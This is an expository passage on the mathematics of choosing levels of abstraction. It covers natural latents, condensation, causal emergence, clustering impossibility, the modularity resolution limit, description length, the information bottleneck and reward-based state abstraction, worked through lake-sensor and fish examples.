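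For Alice, the whole million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so an empty latent, which contains no information, is very nearly natural. The errors are about $10^6 \times 2^{-50}$ bits in each case, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure and the one also used for the mediation error. A 50-bit difference in predictions can therefore produce a million-bit difference in latents, and a longer message would make the mismatch larger.

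It is debatable how much of a defect this is. One commenter under the post pointed out that a single clever experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and that researchers who read about it may rightly reorganise their concepts. Alice and Bob also disagree about as strongly as two people can on whether the channel works, and people and AI systems with largely overlapping evidence are unlikely to disagree that strongly very often. But the example rules out a general guarantee that agents with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same natural latents.

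Choosing the latent more carefully partly fixes this. The new latent is a collection of fresh values, one for each part, drawn using that part's probabilities given all the other parts. Alice's new latent usually contains the message and Bob's is usually noise, so the two still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. However, Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the message. Wentworth later proved a bound of this kind for any two sets of predictions, but it grows with the number of parts, and he called it mediocre.

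Another approach is to look for latents that stay natural when the weights in a mixture of models change. Suppose a firm predicts share prices by averaging several models. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves that a latent that stays natural under every choice of weights is also natural for each model separately. If one model produced random prices, a latent that was natural for the others would fail this test once that model got enough weight.

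### How the parts set the level

The second assumption, that the agents agree on the parts, is more relevant to levels. Suppose the oxygen in a large lake is either high or low overall, with equal probability, and call this bit $G$. The lake has 20 regions, and the oxygen in each matches $G$ with probability 0.9. Each region has 100 sensors, each of which reads its region correctly with probability 0.8. All the errors are independent.

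If the parts are the 2,000 sensors, $G$ is not a natural latent. A sensor's reading matches $G$ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the sensors were independent given $G$, two of them would both match it with probability 0.74² = 0.5476. For two sensors in the same region, the actual probability is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.58, because both are affected if their region differs from the rest of the lake. This dependence is only 0.02 bits for one pair, but the mediation error over the whole network is about 200 bits.

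The list of all 20 regional bits does work. Given the list, all that is left is the sensors' own independent errors, so mediation is exact. If one sensor is missing, the majority of the other 99 in its region still gives the regional bit, with less than one chance in ten billion of being wrong. (A single sensor could not do this, so only the drop-one-part version holds.)

If we treat each region, with all of its sensors, as a single part, the list of regional bits now fails. When region 7 is missing, the other 19 regions reveal $G$ almost perfectly, but a guess at region 7's own bit is right only about 90% of the time, so an average of 0.47 bits of the list is lost. $G$ passes because the regions are independent given $G$ and a majority vote of any 19 of them gets $G$ wrong only about four times in a million. For someone who studies region 7 alone, with its 100 sensors as the parts, the natural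 latent is that region's bit.

Even two equal halves of the network can give different answers:

| Parts | Natural latent | Version of redundancy it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 single sensors | The 20 regional bits | Drop-one-part |
| 20 whole regions | $G$ | Drop-one-part |
| The 100 sensors in region 7 | Region 7's bit | Drop-one-part |
| Two halves, each with 50 sensors from every region | The 20 regional bits | Both |
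| Two halves, each with 10 whole regions | $G$ | Both |

Nobody has to want anything for these answers to come out as they do. But someone has to say what the parts are.

If small parts are independent given some latent, so are the larger parts made by merging them. The natural latent of the small parts therefore satisfies mediation for the larger parts, and by the theorem it determines their natural latent. As long as natural latents exist at both levels, merging parts can only keep the latent the same or remove information from it. The latents therefore form a hierarchy, with the finest division at the bottom. In the lake, the 20 regional bits determine $G$ by majority vote, but they cannot be recovered from $G$.

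Divisions that cut across each other have no such ordering, and anything can be divided in a great many ways. On LessWrong, the online forum where much of this research appears, Robert Adragna used a collection of dogs to raise this problem. All of them share whatever makes them dogs. Those with grey fur and three legs share some further properties, so they may have a natural latent of their own, as may every other subset. Which of these latents should we expect an AI system to learn?

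A commenter under *Natural Latents The Math* observed that human beings pose a similar problem. Children resemble one another in ways that people in general do not, and so do the members of every ethnic group. A latent that makes individual people independent has to contain what the members of each such group have in common. It therefore contains far more information than the ordinary concept of a human being, just as the list of regional bits contains far more than $G$. So even when the obvious parts have a natural latent, it may not be the concept people have a word for.

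### Distance

Distance between the parts matters as well. In the party game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what they heard from the one before. A result that Wentworth calls the *Telephone Theorem* describes what can survive a very long line of players. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$-th player hears. No player can add information about the original, so

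$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

The information that a message carries about the original never increases from one player to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and far down the line each step loses almost none of it. If a step loses none, neighbouring players' messages lead to exactly the same conclusions about the original. Those conclusions are a quantity that one could calculate from either message, so the whisper leaves it unchanged. In the limit of great distance, the only information about the original message that survives is in quantities that each step conserves.

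The argument works for any chain in which each link depends only on the one before, including a physical system at successive moments. Imagine a carp that never leaves its pond, moves to the other end about once a year, and changes depth several times a day. Its positions now and a minute later share a depth, an end and a pond. Two positions a week apart share only the end and the pond, and two ten years apart share only the pond. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this example. If one component of a system almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, that component is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period.

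This depends on a gap between fast and slow changes. For the perch in the earlier table, the gap is too small. Its end is neither reliably conserved nor forgotten from one hour to the next, and over several days even that partial connection disappears, so its end is not a good natural latent over any length of time. For the carp, several lengths of time work well, and each gives a different level. The theorem applies at the far end of the line and does not determine what distance an observer should use.

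### Latents for many groups at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) assigns latents to many groups of variables at the same time, so it doesn't have to choose a single division. *Condensation* (2025), a review by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk looks up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps with, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The best set of notebooks keeps the pile small. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook had its own chapter on them, a visitor who asked about both subjects would get that chapter twice, so it is better to put the chapter in a third notebook with both tags.

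In the theory, the questions are *given variables* and the notebooks are latents. A latent's *scope* is the set of given variables that it helps to reconstruct. *Elementary condensation* (2026), by Jan Kirchner, works through a small case. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each of which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word. Someone who asks about the first two words then reads the topic twice, for a total of 4 bits, although the two words together contain only 3 bits of information. To avoid this, the topic can be stored once, with all three words as its scope, along with 1 more bit for each word. Answering any question then requires reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. If the topic has the wrong scope, such as the last two words only, some questions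 again require reading it twice.

Eisenstat calls a set of latents a *perfect condensation* if answering a question never takes more information than the answer contains. He proved that for any two perfect condensations of the same given variables, and any scope, the latents with that scope or a wider one contain the same information in both. A version of this result also holds for nearly perfect condensations.

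The lake's natural set of latents has three layers. At the top is $G$, whose scope is all 2,000 sensors. Below it, each region has a latent that records whether the region differs from the lake as a whole, and each sensor has one that records whether it is in error. Because the set includes every level, nobody has to decide whether the parts are sensors or regions. To answer a question about the whole network, the clerk fetches about 1,454 bits, which is almost exactly the information in the answer. But for a question about a single sensor, the clerk fetches 2.19 bits (1 for $G$, 0.47 for the region and 0.72 for the sensor), although the reading contains only 1 bit. The excess arises because one noisy reading doesn't reveal $G$ or the state of its region.

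Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes the theory for such cases. In almost perfect condensation, a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough number of the variables in its scope. Counting variables still doesn't quite fit the lake, because 100 sensors in one region reveal much less about $G$ than 100 sensors spread over all the regions. Eisenstat notices the same problem with measurements of colour at nearby points, and suggests replacing the count with a rule about how well the measurements cover the area.

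He expects two sets of latents to match one to one if their scopes are different enough. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent describes the tree's overall shape and others describe its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, someone can infer the tree's shape without looking at a particular branch, and the two levels stay distinct. If the sizes are closer, they may need information about that branch to infer the tree's shape.

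Some systems, like the turbulent pond, have no separation of sizes. Eisenstat's simplest example is a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly goes one step left or right at random. One analyst might record where the walker was halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might divide the time at different points. Both hierarchies describe the walk well but have no variables in common, though a few variables from one are usually enough to estimate any given variable in the other. Two agents could therefore translate between such hierarchies without sharing concepts at any level.

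Condensation still has to start from its given variables. Demski recommends thinking of these as the questions that interest us, and reports that Eisenstat avoided calling them observations because dividing what we observe into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The choice of variables can affect which latents appear, as Demski shows in a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026). In one version of the theory, which counts written symbols, recording a single coin flip always takes at least one symbol, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. Knowing the coin's bias can't shorten the record, so the bias does not appear among the latents unless each given variable is a run of several flips. As a way around this, Demski suggests letting different symbols add different amounts to the count.

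Kirchner found the same dependence in experiments on small language models. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One test used sequences of eight items with seven artificial concepts arranged as a tree, with one concept for all eight items, one for each half and one for each adjacent pair. The autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On random stretches of text from the web, however, no method found anything worth sharing between positions. The given variables were the first word, the second word and so on, and the fifth word of a random stretch has no regular role. Kirchner suspects that phrases or clauses would work better. He did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree, which is the most important claim for natural abstraction.

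### Hierarchies without global levels

Thane Ruthenis is also trying to build a hierarchy from all the groups at once. His *Research Agenda* aims at an AI system that produces a model of the world that people can read, organised from the top down. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* sketches a procedure. It lists every subset of the variables and finds the information that all members of each subset contain. It then removes from each subset any of this information that a larger subset already has, so that the information is stored only at the highest place it belongs. Finally, it deletes the subsets that have nothing left. The rest form a partial order, in which some subsets are above others and some are not comparable.

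In a toy shop, for instance, a variable near the top could distinguish toys from other products, with toy cars and construction sets below it. A Lego car belongs under both, and neither category is above the other. Likewise, a person in a city may work for a company and belong to a political movement, two larger systems that hardly affect each other.

Ruthenis also points out that hierarchies are uneven. Earth has cells, organisms, populations and societies, while Mars has fewer layers, so no single setting could move a description of the whole world from level 3 to level 4. In the pond, cells and fish lie between molecules and the ecosystem, but there are no comparable stages between molecules and waves.

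The procedure has serious problems. A list of every subset of 2,000 sensors would have about $10^{602}$ entries. If the procedure were applied strictly to single sensors, it would find no regional bits, because no sensor contains its region's bit with certainty, so the sensors would first have to be merged into larger parts. Also, some facts about a whole are not in any of its parts. For example, you need to see both of two independent random bits to tell whether they are equal. Similarly, no atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. Ruthenis calls this *synergistic information* and proposes computing it for each subset and treating the results as extra variables. This makes the description longer than necessary, since two random bits become three, and he regards the problem as unsolved.

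### What could fix the parts

If goals play no role in producing the candidates, something else must determine the parts. A commenter under *Natural Latents The Math* suggested space and time, arguing that causes act locally and an agent's sensors and limbs are each in one place, so the world is already divided into small regions of space and time. The lake's sensors can be split into two halves that each contain half the sensors from every region, or into two halves made of whole regions. Locality favours the second split, because only its halves are connected areas of the lake, and the natural latent is then $G$. But locality does not determine how large the parts should be, since single sensors and whole regions are both compact areas and have different latents. The commenter accepted that this freedom remains, but expected locality to determine most of the choice.

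Many useful groupings also ignore location. Perch and roach swim in the same water, so a biologist who wants to know what perch have in common has to group the fish by species. Another discussion under the same post concerns three boxes of doughnuts that all have the same proportion of large to small doughnuts, though only the first two have the same proportion of vanilla to chocolate. If the parts are whole doughnuts, the extra similarity between the first two boxes makes it harder to define a latent for all three. One suggestion was to treat each doughnut's size and flavour as separate parts, so that the sizes have a latent that covers all three boxes.

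The person who suggested redefining the parts also recognised a problem with it. Almost everything in the world is correlated with everything else to some degree, so someone who can redefine the parts at will can nearly always find a latent that they share, and passing the test then means little. A good method should find a concept in a thousand trees but none in a mixture of trees, car tyres, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers.

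Simon's near-decomposability is a stricter way to draw the boundaries. Good candidates for parts are groups like the rooms of his building, where interactions are fast within each group and slow between groups. This gap in speed also limits how large a part can be. The method works for the lake if water mixes quickly within regions and slowly between them. It doesn't pick out any division of the random walk, and it allows more than one division of a system with several gaps. Another commenter proposed searching through every possible division and keeping the latents that score highest on some measure of usefulness. For the result not to depend on an agent's goals, that measure can't be usefulness to a particular agent.

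## Can one level be best without any goal?

A level can be scored without reference to any goal, by how much its present state determines its future. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a score of this kind in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), and found that a coarse description sometimes scores higher than a fully detailed one. If such a score always ranked one level highest, that level would be best for every agent, and an agent's goals would have much less effect on which level it uses.

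### Effective information

The score is called *effective information*, or EI. To calculate it, we put the system into each of its $n$ states equally often and see which state comes next. If $X$ is the state we choose and $Y$ is the state that follows, EI is the mutual information between them:

$$EI = I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad P(X=x) = \tfrac{1}{n}$$

It is highest when each state always leads to a different next state. It is zero when every state leads to the same next state or when the next state is completely random.

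The standard example, from Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), has four states, which we can picture as four ponds. Wide channels connect three of them, so a fish in any of the three is equally likely to be in each of them an hour later. The fourth pond is cut off, and a fish there stays there. If we put fish into the four ponds equally often, they are still evenly spread an hour later, so $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. For the three quarters of fish that start in a connected pond, $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits of uncertainty remain about where they will be. For the rest there is none. So

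$$EI = 2 - 0.75 \times 1.585 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Now we merge the three connected ponds into one state. This leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. Choosing each state half the time gives an EI of 1 bit, which is more than the full description gave. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. With eight ponds, seven of them connected, the full description has an EI of only 0.54 bits. As the number of connected ponds grows, its EI falls towards zero, but the merged description still gives 1 bit.

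Merging leaves fewer states to choose from but can make each one more reliable. Hoel writes EI as $\log_2 n$ times *effectiveness*, which runs from 0 to 1. For the four ponds this is 2 × 0.41, and after merging it is 1 × 1. Hoel compares the coarse level to an error-correcting code. Someone who sent messages by choosing which pond to put a fish in would make many errors with four signals but none with two.

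EI does not always favour coarse descriptions. For the perch that moved between the ends and depths of a pond, the full detail scores 0.64 bits and the end alone scores 0.53. Merging can't raise the score because every row and column of the perch's table contains the same four numbers in a different order. Hoel shows that the full detail is always best in systems with this kind of symmetry.

### Who sets the odds?

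In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain was only "a normalization issue". In the four-pond calculation, the isolated pond gets a quarter of the fish before merging and half after. If it gets a quarter both times, both levels score 0.81 bits, and if it gets half both times, both score 1 bit. When the odds match, the detailed level can never score lower than the merged one, because anyone who knows which pond a fish is in also knows whether that pond is connected.

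Hoel's reply, *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), defends using separate odds for each level. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter tries "up" and "down" equally often, without first counting the arrangements of atoms that amount to each and weighting the trials to match. This fairly describes how people run experiments, but the experimenter has already chosen "up" and "down" as the states to test. Each level then gets its own experiment, and comparing the results doesn't show that the coarse level contains information the fine one lacks.

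Hoel had suggested earlier that the odds might come from nature, since whatever drives a system may push it into some states more often than others. The best level would then depend on what drives the system, and when an agent controls the system, that includes the agent.

The score also depends on what counts as one state. Suppose a surveyor maps the isolated pond as three basins, with fish mixing among them as freely as among the connected ponds. There are now six states in two groups of three, and the full detail scores $\log_2 6 - \log_2 3 = 1$ bit. Merging each group into one state no longer raises the score, so the causal emergence disappears even though the water hasn't changed.

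Joe Dewhurst's *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) makes a more philosophical objection. Anyone who changes a system's coarse state must also change its detailed state, so the coarse level adds no causal power and is only a different description of the system. Even if this is right, one description could still be objectively more informative than another, which is enough to rank levels.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's 2016 paper, argues that the method can produce ambiguous interventions, the same problem as with total cholesterol. It also argues that the result can depend on whether one leaves out a variable before or after merging states.

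Hoel accepted in 2021 that nobody had proved EI to be the one correct measure. But *Consilience in Causation* tested more than a dozen measures of causation and found gains at coarse levels with all of them, with EI the most conservative. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one formula, though different measures could still give the highest score to different levels.

### From one winner to several contributors

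In the 2021 reply, Hoel still held that causal descriptions are ordered "and there is a best one". Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) abandons this view and faults the original theory for finding only one level and ignoring the rest. A computer, for example, works at the levels of its circuits, machine code and operating system.

The new version adds up two quantities. *Determinism* is how reliably a state leads to one next state, and *specificity* is how far different states lead to different ones. Subtracting 1 from their sum puts the score, CP, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the old effectiveness under another name:

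$$CP = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{\log_2 n}$$

Hoel then merges states step by step and credits each level with any increase in score over the previous level. In one system of eight states, CP starts at 0.66 and rises to 1 as four interchangeable states merge, and further merging adds nothing.

Dividing by $\log_2 n$ also changes the argument with Aaronson. If the isolated pond gets a quarter of the fish at both levels, each level still gives 0.81 bits. CP divides this by 2 for the four ponds and by 1 for the merged pair, so it rises from 0.41 to 0.81. Hoel can therefore say that causal emergence no longer depends on the uniform odds, although the recommendation is still to use them. Aaronson's point about information still holds, because the coarse level scores higher only as a share of the most its fewer states could convey.

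A single series of merges covers only some of the possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, consider all of them. A grouping gets credit only if its CP is higher than that of every finer grouping that could be merged into it. One of their systems has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. Of its 52 possible groupings, only five get credit, and the division into source, cycle and sinks gets the most.

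The same method gives a clear answer for the perch:

| What we record | EI (bits) | CP | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| End | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other eleven groupings gets any credit either. Closure left five candidates, and this test cuts them to two, the full detail and the end. The old score, EI, ranks the full detail above the end, and the new score, CP, reverses that order.

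A single level can be best without any goal in special cases. Jansma and Hoel built systems of seven states, with 877 possible groupings, in which a single coarse level gets credit. They used cycles, which become simpler only when all their states are merged into one. In general, however, their method returns a short list of levels, as the shared-candidates reply requires. The method also requires knowing every transition probability in advance, and the largest systems they studied had only 40 states.

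The starting list of states still affects the credit. A switch that stays where we put it has a CP of 1, so no coarser level could improve on it. If we also record a fresh coin flip at every step, the four-state description has a CP of 0.5, so the level that ignores the coin now gets a credit of 0.5 for describing the same switch. The credit changes, but the switch's position is the best level in both cases.

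Other recent work leaves similar choices open. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still sets the coarse variable to each of its values equally often. *A Law of Emergence* (2025), whose full title places maximum causal power at intermediate scales, fixes the odds of the coarse states and makes everything else as random as possible, because the results might otherwise reflect a badly chosen probe more than the system. This still leaves open how to set the odds of the coarse states. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, some later versions of Hoel's theory also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to an accuracy that someone has to choose.

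### Why no rule for grouping can have everything

The same problem arises when we group things by similarity, even though no causes or probabilities are involved. A clustering rule sorts items into groups based on the distances between them, where "distance" can be any measure of how different two items are. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can meet three simple conditions at once.

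The first, *scale-invariance*, requires that the groups stay the same when all the distances are multiplied by the same number, as when we switch from metres to feet. The second, *richness*, requires that every possible grouping of the items can result from some set of distances. The third, *consistency*, requires that the groups stay the same when distances within groups shrink or don't change and distances between groups grow or don't change.

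Four roach are enough to show how the proof works. By richness, the rule must put all four in one shoal for some distances and split them into two pairs for others. Suppose it returns one shoal when every fish is 1 metre from every other, and two pairs when the fish in each pair are 1 metre apart and all other distances are 10 metres.

Now suppose each fish in the single shoal moves to 0.1 metres from its partner, while the other distances stay at 1 metre. Fish in the same group have only moved closer, so by consistency the rule must still return one shoal. But multiplying these distances by ten puts partners 1 metre apart and other fish 10 metres apart, for which the rule returns two pairs. Scale-invariance requires the two answers to be the same, so we have a contradiction.

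The same holds for other distances and for any grouping paired with a finer version of it. A scale-invariant and consistent rule can never return a grouping for one set of distances and a subdivision of that grouping for another. These two conditions therefore prevent a rule from moving between levels, but richness requires it to do so.

Giving up any one condition removes the contradiction. *Single linkage*, for example, joins the closest items first and then joins groups across wider and wider gaps until it reaches a stopping point. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, scale-invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, such as 2 metres, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance. Each version satisfies the other two conditions, but someone has to supply the number, the distance or the fraction.

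Consistency is the easiest condition to give up. When the four roach drew together into two tight pairs, it became quite reasonable to see two groups instead of one, but consistency forbids this change.

The rule can instead return more than one grouping. Without a stopping point, single linkage produces a tree in which the roach join into pairs at 0.1 metres and into a shoal at 1 metre. Changing the units changes the distances on the tree but not the groupings. Under these conditions, Kleinberg's theorem therefore rules out a general method for choosing one level, but not a method that finds several. However, a tree for a thousand fish can contain up to a thousand groupings, and most will be of no interest.

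### The resolution limit

Networks show how a score can impose a level of its own. In a food web, for instance, each link joins a predator to its prey, and ecologists look for groups of species with many links inside the group and few to the outside. The usual score for a division into groups is *modularity*:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link-ends attached to the group's members. The first term is the share of links inside the group, and the second is the share we would expect if link-ends were paired at random.

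In *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), Fortunato and Barthélemy tested modularity on a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five members, all linked to one another, and a single link connects it to the next group. Although the groups are very distinct, keeping them separate gives a modularity of 0.876, while merging neighbours into pairs gives a higher score, 0.888. Two ways of pairing them score equally well, because each group can join the neighbour on either side.

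This happens because modularity compares the links between groups with the number expected at random. Each group has 22 of the network's 660 link-ends, so we would expect 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links between any two groups. Neighbours have one, which is more than expected, so they are merged. In a ring of only 20 groups, we would expect 1.1 links, so one link is fewer than expected and the groups stay separate. Whether two neighbours are merged therefore depends on how many groups there are elsewhere in the ring. In general, modularity can miss groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, where $L$ is the total number of links in the network, and much larger groups if they have many links to the outside. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, warns that many small groups in real networks may go unnoticed, because such networks usually contain groups of very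 different sizes.

One remedy is to multiply the second term by an adjustable number $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ favours smaller groups. Analysts can then scan across values of $\gamma$ and keep the groupings that stay best over a wide range, or *plateau*. In the ring of 30, the pairs are best from a $\gamma$ of about 0.45 to 1.4, a threefold range. The true groups are best from 1.4 to roughly 30, about a twentyfold range, so the scan corrects the original mistake. If the groups themselves formed well-separated clusters, the clusters could also have a wide plateau, and the scan would give two levels.

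A single setting for the whole network can still fail. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) that low settings merge small groups and high settings split large ones, and that when group sizes vary enough, no setting avoids both errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 links, half of them inside one large group whose members are linked at random. Splitting this group in two raises the score once $\gamma$ passes 2, if not sooner. But two of the five-member groups with one link between them stay separate only if $\gamma$ is above 4.1, so any setting gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

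Lancichinetti and Fortunato add that other methods can easily find some of the groups that modularity misses, so those groups can still be real and observers can still agree about them. Modularity's failure to find them means that one setting may not suit every part of a system, much as Ruthenis found no single level 3 that would suit both Earth and Mars.

### The shortest description

Dewhurst suggests reading Hoel's theory through Ladyman and Ross's account of real patterns. Many levels can count as real on that account, because a pattern does not have to be better than every other pattern. The *minimum description length* principle is stricter. It selects the model that gives the shortest total description, counting both the bits needed to state the model and the bits needed to record the data with its help.

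The lake with 2,000 sensors in 20 regions is a good test. Leaving aside the cost of stating the model, these are the average lengths of a record of every reading:

| Levels in the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 2,000 |
| Lake and sensors | 1,654 |
| Regions and sensors | 1,464 |
| Lake, regions and sensors | 1,454 |

If we could add only one level above the sensors, we should add the regions. But the shortest record uses both levels above the sensors, which gives the same three layers as condensation. Keeping several levels reduces the description length here because each one removes repetition that the others leave in.

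How many levels to keep depends on how much data there is. Adding the lake to a description that already has the regions saves 9.6 bits per set of readings. If it takes 50 bits to state the extra part of the model, and the lake's state is independent from one set to the next, adding the lake makes the total description shorter from the sixth set onward. With fewer sets, the shorter description leaves the lake out. The coding language also matters, since one with a brief expression for "the whole lake" would make the extra level worthwhile with fewer sets. With enough data this difference stops mattering. No algorithm can find the shortest possible description of arbitrary data, so in practice people compare descriptions within a coding scheme they have chosen.

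The choice of data matters more. Suppose an observer has only one sensor in each of the 20 regions. Listing the 20 readings takes 20 bits, and storing the state of the lake first reduces this to 17.5. Storing the regions' states as well would raise the total to 24.8, because each region's state now helps to predict only one reading. Two observers who both have all 2,000 sensors should keep the same three levels, whatever they want to know about the lake. For the observer with 20 sensors, storing the regions' states doesn't shorten the description, and more readings from the same sensors would not change that.

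## How a goal or a question selects a level

Scores that ignore purpose usually leave several levels to choose from. Specifying what a summary is for narrows the choice much further, and there is exact mathematics describing how.

### What to keep and how finely

A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits to store than a recording, and it is an excellent summary for someone who wants to know what was said, but a poor one for someone trying to identify the speaker. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) use speech to argue that a good summary is not well defined until we choose a *relevance variable*, the quantity that the summary has to predict.

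Let $X$ be the full detail (the recording), $Y$ the relevance variable (the words, or the speaker's identity) and $T$ the summary. The method looks for the $T$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the detail, and $I(T;Y)$ is the number of bits it gives about $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of storage to accept for each bit gained about $Y$. If $\beta$ is zero, the summary stores nothing and everything goes into one group. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the summary keeps every difference that affects the prediction of $Y$.

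Suppose an angler uses a small dead fish as bait. Pike take it 90% of the time, perch 80%, roach 20% and bream 10%, and the four species are equally common. If $X$ is the species and $Y$ is whether the fish takes the bait, the best summary changes with $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | Groups |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | All fish together |
| From 2 to about 50 | Pike and perch; roach and bream |
| Above about 50 | Each species separately |

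The groups come apart gradually. In the best summary, a fish of species $x$ goes into group $t$ with a probability that depends on how well the group's average behaviour matches its own:

$$p(t \mid x) \propto p(t)\; 2^{-\beta\, D_{KL}\left(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\right)}$$

A pike goes into the group of keen biters 84% of the time when $\beta$ is 2.2 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 3. The two groups stay best over a wide range as $\beta$ rises further, because knowing a fish's species gives 0.40 bits of information about whether it will take the bait, barely more than the 0.39 bits from knowing its group, and takes twice as much storage.

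Changing $\beta$ moves the angler up or down one hierarchy, from fish in general to predators and others, and then to species. Two anglers might use different levels of this hierarchy if one has a better memory. Changing $Y$ can produce a different hierarchy. Someone who wants to predict whether a fish is in a shoal would first separate pike, which mostly live alone, from the other three species, and no value of $\beta$ would lead the angler to that grouping.

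Some of the goal-free tests are special cases of this method. Suppose $X$ is a system's past, $Y$ is its future and $\beta$ is very large. The summary then merges two histories only if they lead to the same predictions, which gives the causal states of computational mechanics. Shalizi and Crutchfield explain this connection in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000). Similarly, if $X$ is one chunk of a gas at equilibrium and $Y$ is another chunk far away, the summary keeps the temperature and pressure, which are the natural latent. So even a test that mentions no goal requires the summary to predict something. Such a test is still fairly neutral, because agents with very different goals often need to predict the future or infer one part of a system from another.

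### One bit of memory

The lake with 20 regions shows how a question can reverse the ranking of two levels. Each region's oxygen matches the state of the lake as a whole, $G$, with probability 0.9. An agent can examine the whole lake, but its memory has room for only one bit. Later, somebody asks it whether the oxygen in a particular region was high or low. These are its chances of answering correctly:

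| What the agent stores | Question about region 7 | Question about another region, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Region 7's bit | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| $G$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Region 7 agrees with another region if both match $G$ or neither does, so the probability that they agree is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A fish farmer whose cages are all in region 7 should store that region's bit, and a water company with pipes all around the lake should store $G$. An agent that expects a mixture of questions should store region 7's bit if more than four ninths of them concern region 7. The lake and what the agent can observe are the same in every case.

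The conflict exists only because memory is scarce. With room for two bits, the agent could store both and would get 1.0 on questions about region 7 and 0.9 on the others. With 20 bits, it could store every region's state and always be right.

In these examples the agent's goal picks one of the lake's natural latents, but an unusual enough goal can favour a summary that the goal-free tests would not find. Suppose an engineer's pump runs only when regions 3 and 11 are in different states, and the engineer needs to know later whether it ran. Always guessing that it did not run is right 82% of the time, and knowing $G$ does not improve on this. The best bit to store is whether the two regions matched, which makes the answer certain. That bit isn't the natural latent of the sensors, of the regions or of either pair of halves considered earlier.

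### Groupings that depend on reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and states and actions bring rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because most realistic problems have too many states to learn about one by one, researchers have proposed many ways of grouping them.

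Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged these proposals in an order, from the strictest condition to the loosest:

| Type | Two states can share a group if | What matters about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model | each action brings the same immediate reward in both, and the same chance of moving to each group | Immediate reward |
| $Q^\pi$ | each action has the same expected total reward in both, under any later policy that treats grouped states alike | Total reward under all such policies |
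| $Q^*$ | each action has the same expected total reward in both, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Total reward under the best policy |
| $a^*$ | the same action is best in both and is worth the same amount | The best action and its value |
| $\pi^*$ | the same action is best in both | The best action |

Each condition implies the one below it, so a grouping that meets one condition also meets all those below it, and lower conditions allow coarser groupings. All five conditions depend on reward. The one part that does not is the top row's requirement about where actions lead, which is lumpability applied to each action separately.

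The perch that moves between the ends and depths of a pond shows how closure and reward work together. Closure allowed five groupings: full detail, no detail, the fish's end, its depth and the diagonal. Suppose a photographer earns a fee for every hour that the fish is at the north end, where the camera is, and can't influence where it goes. The strictest test now also requires all the states in a group to earn the same fee. Only full detail and the end pass, and the end is the coarser of the two. If the camera is near the surface and covers both ends, the coarsest grouping that passes is depth. If it covers only the north end near the surface, only full detail passes. If the fee is the same wherever the fish is, a single group is enough, because the photographer has no reason to tell the states apart.

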